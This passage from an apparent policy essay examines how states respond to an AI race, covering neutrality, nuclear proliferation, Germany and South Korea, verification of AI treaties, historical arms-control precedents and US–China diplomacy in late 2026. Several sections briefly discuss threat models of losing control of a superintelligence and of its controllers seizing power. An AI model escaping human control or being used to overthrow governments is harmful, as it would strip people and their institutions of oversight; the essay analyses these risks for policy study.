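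#### Neutrality

A neutral state can buy American chips, use Chinese open-weight models and avoid becoming a target for either side. This hedging appeals even to allies. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments plan to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they can, and build without them where they can't.

Neutrality protects a country only while stronger states have little to gain by violating it. Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914 because its plan for attacking France ran through the country. A neutral state with a vital chip plant or a good site for data centres would be in more danger than one with neither. Both sides might also restrict its access to their best models.

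#### Nuclear weapons

If ordinary armies become obsolete while nuclear deterrence survives, more governments may follow North Korea in seeking nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, though only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

To build a nuclear arsenal, a government would need enriched uranium or plutonium, a working design, missiles to carry the weapons, and a way to hide or protect them. Japan already has many tonnes of separated plutonium and an advanced space industry, so it could probably build a first device much sooner than a country starting with enrichment. Protecting its weapons would take longer than building the first one.

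A new nuclear arsenal is weakest at the start, because an attacker can destroy a handful of launchers much more reliably than a hundred. It would therefore be least useful against the leading AI state, with its superb sensors, though it could still deter a neighbour with ordinary ones. A country building an arsenal would also risk sanctions, a preventive attack and the loss of its alliance. It might be less safe for several years and end up with a deterrent that the leading state could already defeat.

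### Germany

Germany has tried to keep the American alliance while paying for substitutes. In March 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its limit on borrowing. That September its defence minister announced plans to spend €35 billion on military space by 2030. Cook notes that European members of NATO rely heavily on American satellites for communications, reconnaissance, targeting and warnings of attack, and the money could reduce that dependence. In February 2026 parliament approved contracts for attack drones from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark.

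Germany's progress in AI is less impressive. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Jülich in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter as many as xAI had installed in Memphis a year earlier. In November 2026 Germany was expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration. It has some leverage, because the best machines from the Dutch company ASML use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. But using that leverage would hurt the Dutch as well as the Americans.

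Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify. It hosts American nuclear bombs and has ordered American F-35 aircraft to carry them, so it depends on the United States for both the bombs and the aircraft. In March 2026 it agreed with France to set up a joint nuclear steering group. France has about 290 warheads, and its president alone would decide whether to use them. Germany may therefore gain French protection in addition to American protection, but it would not control either country's weapons.

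### South Korea

South Korea has committed itself more firmly to the American side. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the November declaration, which covers technology whose theft would bring "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. In Walt's terms, South Korea is balancing even though it is joining the leader in AI, because its main fears are North Korea and China.

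South Korea is also trying to reduce its dependence. In 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build national AI models, and Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Even with its own models, South Korea would still rely on an American company for chips. American AI also depends on South Korea, because two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. A halt in supply would hurt American AI within months, which gives Seoul more immediate leverage than the Dutch have. But it would also hurt two of South Korea's biggest exporters and anger the United States, which protects the country.

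American protection has limits. In 2025 the United States moved Patriot batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for about half a year. In polls that year, about three-quarters of South Koreans said they wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung has rejected the idea. In November 2025 the United States approved his plan for conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process that could lead to uranium enrichment for civilian use. If a later government decided to build nuclear weapons, enrichment plants would let it do so sooner.

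South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew an army division from the country. When the United States found out, it threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, and South Korea backed down. The United States could make the same threat today, and it could also threaten to cut off South Korea's access to AI models and chips.

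## Arms control between the leader and the laggards

A treaty could limit the leader's AI as well as everyone else's, which no ally can achieve by bargaining for access to it. Lagging states therefore have a reason to want one. A leader that expects to win has much less reason, because it would give up victory in exchange for promises from states it could soon safely ignore.

The leader might change its mind if it feared losing control of its own AI. That fear could grow as it got closer to winning. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22, 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. The leader could slow down alone, but only until its lead ran out. To pause for longer, it would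 need its rivals to pause too.

The leader may also accept limits because it fears that a rival will attack its data centres. This fear will fade if the leader comes to believe it can disarm the rival, so lagging states should ask for limits early. They also need limits that are slow to undo, because the commitment problem applies to treaties too. Scrapping interceptors would be such a limit, since the leader would need years to replace them, whereas it could break a promise about software within hours.

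A government that doubts its lead might prefer rules to a race it could lose, or it might race harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. If each thinks it is winning, neither will want a treaty.

A lagging state can also offer something in exchange. China, for example, could stop enlarging its nuclear arsenal, but it would want a lot in return. President Trump told Fox News in November that when he raises the idea, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 American weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That is over half the American stockpile. A more balanced trade might limit both Chinese missiles and American orbiting interceptors, since each weapon makes the other less useful.

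### Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a sensible leading state shouldn't want to race. They borrow two assumptions from people who want America to race. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. The paper doesn't defend these assumptions, but argues that if both are true, racing defeats its own purpose.

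Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The leader would be safe from attack if the rival didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader could try to hide the project, but the data centres are too big to conceal. The rival might also hold back if it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem either, because stopping China from keeping up by stealing American research would give it more reason to use force.

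A leader that avoided war would still have to control a machine able to defeat any army, including its own. Katzke and Futerman think only a very sudden jump in ability would produce such a machine before rivals caught up or interfered, and that kind of jump would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States won the race and controlled the machine, the few people in charge of it could overthrow the government, and the country might lose its democracy.

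They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's number comes first.)

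Let p be the chance that the rival holds back, and W the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth Wp + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better if

p > 1 / (11 − W)

Katzke and Futerman set W at 2, which means a state needs to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival won't race. They therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could prevent a race. But if W is 8, the state must be 33 percent sure, and if it is 9, 50 percent. At 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough. A president who trusts his engineers and expects to use victory well could easily put W above 10.

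Racing can be the better choice even under their own assumptions. In another of their examples, America sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally disastrous, America should race. To be better than racing, a treaty would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

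The premises are open to doubt too. Pimpale's route to disarming a rival needs cheap satellites and a lead of some years, but no sudden jump in ability, so a leader could take it with less risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see gradual progress and interfere or catch up, which is likely as long as leads are short. The premise that governments understand superintelligence and want only to survive is harder to defend. Beijing's view of superintelligence is unclear, and some national leaders want to dominate their rivals as well as be safe from them.

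Katzke and Futerman's least convincing claim is that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. The companies that sell chatbots to offices are also trying to automate AI research, often in the same data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far less computing power.

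### What an inspector could count

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also show its enemy what to bomb. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is easiest when the military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. By that test, some possible limits on AI and the weapons it might improve are far more practical than others.

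| What a treaty limits | What an inspector could count | What a state could hide | Found before it paid off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Advanced chips, large data centres, electricity use | Small groups of chips, better training methods | Probably, if the violation needs many chips |
| AI for weapons research | Flight tests and the chips at known laboratories | What researchers ask the AI | Probably not |
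| Orbiting interceptors | Launches and satellites | The purpose of some satellites | Yes, for a large system |
| Submarine tracking | Seabed sensors, ships, some underwater drones | Software that analyses existing data | Equipment probably, software no |
| AI in nuclear command | Very little | Almost everything | Probably not |

Chips are the best starting point for arms control because inspectors could count nearly all the most advanced ones as they leave TSMC's factories. Counting chips becomes less useful as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that now takes 100 times the permitted computing to train would fit under the limit in about four years.

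A limit on using AI for weapons research faces Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A naval engineer who wants a better way to filter sonar noise may ask an AI the same question as a whale biologist. An inspector would have to read the navy's questions to tell the two uses apart, and no navy would allow that. A ban on certain tests or weapons would be easier to check.

Limits on orbiting interceptors would be much easier to verify, because rivals can watch every launch. Putting the 7,800 interceptors in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate into orbit would take 156 launches, with 50 on each rocket. A state could disguise a few as ordinary satellites, but it would have to hide hundreds to stop even one missile. Agreeing on what counts as an interceptor would be harder, since a satellite that can hit a missile may also be a weapon against other satellites.

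Navies want to keep the equipment that tracks missile submarines because it also finds submarines that threaten their ships. One old idea is to give each side's missile submarines an agreed patrol area where the other side may not hunt them. A state could watch for ships and drones entering its own area, but it couldn't stop the other side from analysing satellite data with better software.

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear command would be hard to verify, because an inspector could see officers at a console but couldn't tell whether they always did what the computer recommended. The promise may be worth having even without inspections. A state that broke it would run much of the risk itself, since a false alarm could start a war that destroyed it.

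### Detection time

Suppose a treaty bans large training runs, and one state secretly gathers 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips would draw about 30 megawatts. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about five months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale that some of the largest models had reached by 2025.

Let h be the chance each month that inspectors or spies discover the chips, T the number of months until the violation pays off, and r the months the other side needs to confirm the discovery and respond. If T is longer than r, the chance of discovery in time is

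1 − (1 − h)^(T − r)

The table assumes that h is 15 percent and r is three months. These are illustrative guesses, and nobody has data from a real treaty of this kind.

| What the violator wants | Months until it pays off | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 5 | 28% |
| Better drones | 12 | 77% |
| A submarine-tracking system | 36 | over 99% |

If better methods cut the required computing by three quarters, training would take about five weeks. The hacking tools would then be ready before the other side could respond, even if it discovered the chips on the first day.

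Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a violator in time if they could detect it while it was still building the data centre. Four extra months, about as long as xAI took to build its data centre in Memphis, would raise the chance of discovering the hacking project in time from 28 to 62 percent. This is a strong argument for tracking chips from the factory instead of waiting to see what someone trains on them.

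### Three precedents

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. No country would have a veto over the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its own veto. Stalin also had a secret bomb programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949, and he didn't want foreigners inspecting his factories. In December 1946 the plan won ten votes in a United Nations commission, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

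An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If it required China to stop training new models while America kept a better one, China would have to agree to stay behind and trust America not to take advantage.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states sometimes formally accept an unequal position. It set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress didn't want to pay for it, and Britain was deep in debt. Japan wanted 7 tons for every 10 American tons, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for 6. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer near home.

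The treaty needed no inspectors, because a shipyard can't easily hide a battleship. But navies moved their money into cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan and the United States also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Many Japanese officers came to resent the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

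A similar ratio for AI chips would be very hard to negotiate. By Segal's figures, America has about five times China's computing capacity, so a 5 to 3 ratio would require America to give up most of its lead or let China build much more.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union defend two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and banned interceptors in orbit. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. By 1972 both sides had enough missiles to overwhelm any defence the other could afford, and the US Senate had approved the first American sites by a single vote. Satellites could check compliance because missile defence needed enormous radars. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the treaty prohibited. The Soviet Union never finished it and admitted the violation in 1989.

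The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, far longer than the naval limits, and ended because the United States, by then the stronger side, no longer wanted it. After the Soviet collapse, the United States worried more about missiles from countries such as North Korea, and it withdrew in June 2002 after giving six months' notice. A leader in AI might likewise sign a treaty while it fears its rival and withdraw once it no longer does.

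### Two proposed treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Its detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), proposes that America and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the chips at a registered site, where inspectors could check their use.

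Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a state would need many undeclared chips to cheat quickly. MIRI also wants to ban research that would make training more efficient, because such research would gradually make the limit ineffective. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, since a researcher can test some ideas on a few chips and describe them in an email.

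States would give up a great deal by signing. The limit on training is about a twentieth of the computing usually estimated for GPT-4, a 2023 model, so nobody could train another model on that scale. A government that expected to win the race safely would not sign. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of war will be enough to enforce an agreement, but MIRI's proposal would let members act against a violator, by force if necessary.

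*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle-sized powers ban dangerous AI research at home and verify one another's compliance. They would restrict trade with countries outside the group, and the pressure on those countries would grow as more joined. Members would also treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their security.

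This plan can start without the United States or China. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined, the group would control supplies that both powers need. But Taiwan and South Korea would probably be among the last to join because they need American protection. Without them, the pressure on the United States would be much weaker.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but not negotiating limits on it. In September the two governments agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

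Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, had chaired a first exchange in the United States that month, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They are well suited to discuss chips and tariffs, but neither commands nuclear forces. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had set the next round for November 27, but there appears to be no public report that it took place.

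Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI start any "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, noted that China's foreign ministry had mentioned human control of AI but not limits on military systems. Washington hasn't explained whether a person must approve each attack or only the whole operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has described how anyone would check compliance.

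The AI race continues. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Some of the people building AI want to build it more slowly. On September 12 Dario Amodei, who in 2024 had called for democracies to gain military superiority through AI, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators even if no other company did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match that promise (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Neither company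 promised to slow down by a fixed amount.

On September 29 Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on what the companies may build, so it gives China little reason to hold back. The auditors could still be useful later, because a treaty would need people who know how to check what an AI company is doing.

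New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia had stopped taking part in 2023. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration has called for an agreement that includes China.

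On the day Trump met Xi, both also met Putin, in what the Arms Control Association called an unprecedented trilateral meeting. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but agreed to no limits. China has long said that the two larger nuclear powers must make deep cuts before it will join arms control with them. Xi didn't repeat that condition in his published remarks, which could be a small sign that China's position is shifting or just an omission. Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, found that the three governments had not even agreed on what to discuss.

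The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with America and China, but America and China have none with each other. China could also open a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages, as America and Russia have. These steps could keep a missile test from being mistaken for an attack, though they wouldn't limit anyone's weapons.

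More ambitiously, the United States, Russia and China could all observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this, since it would probably stay below 700 even if it filled all its launchers. But the council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
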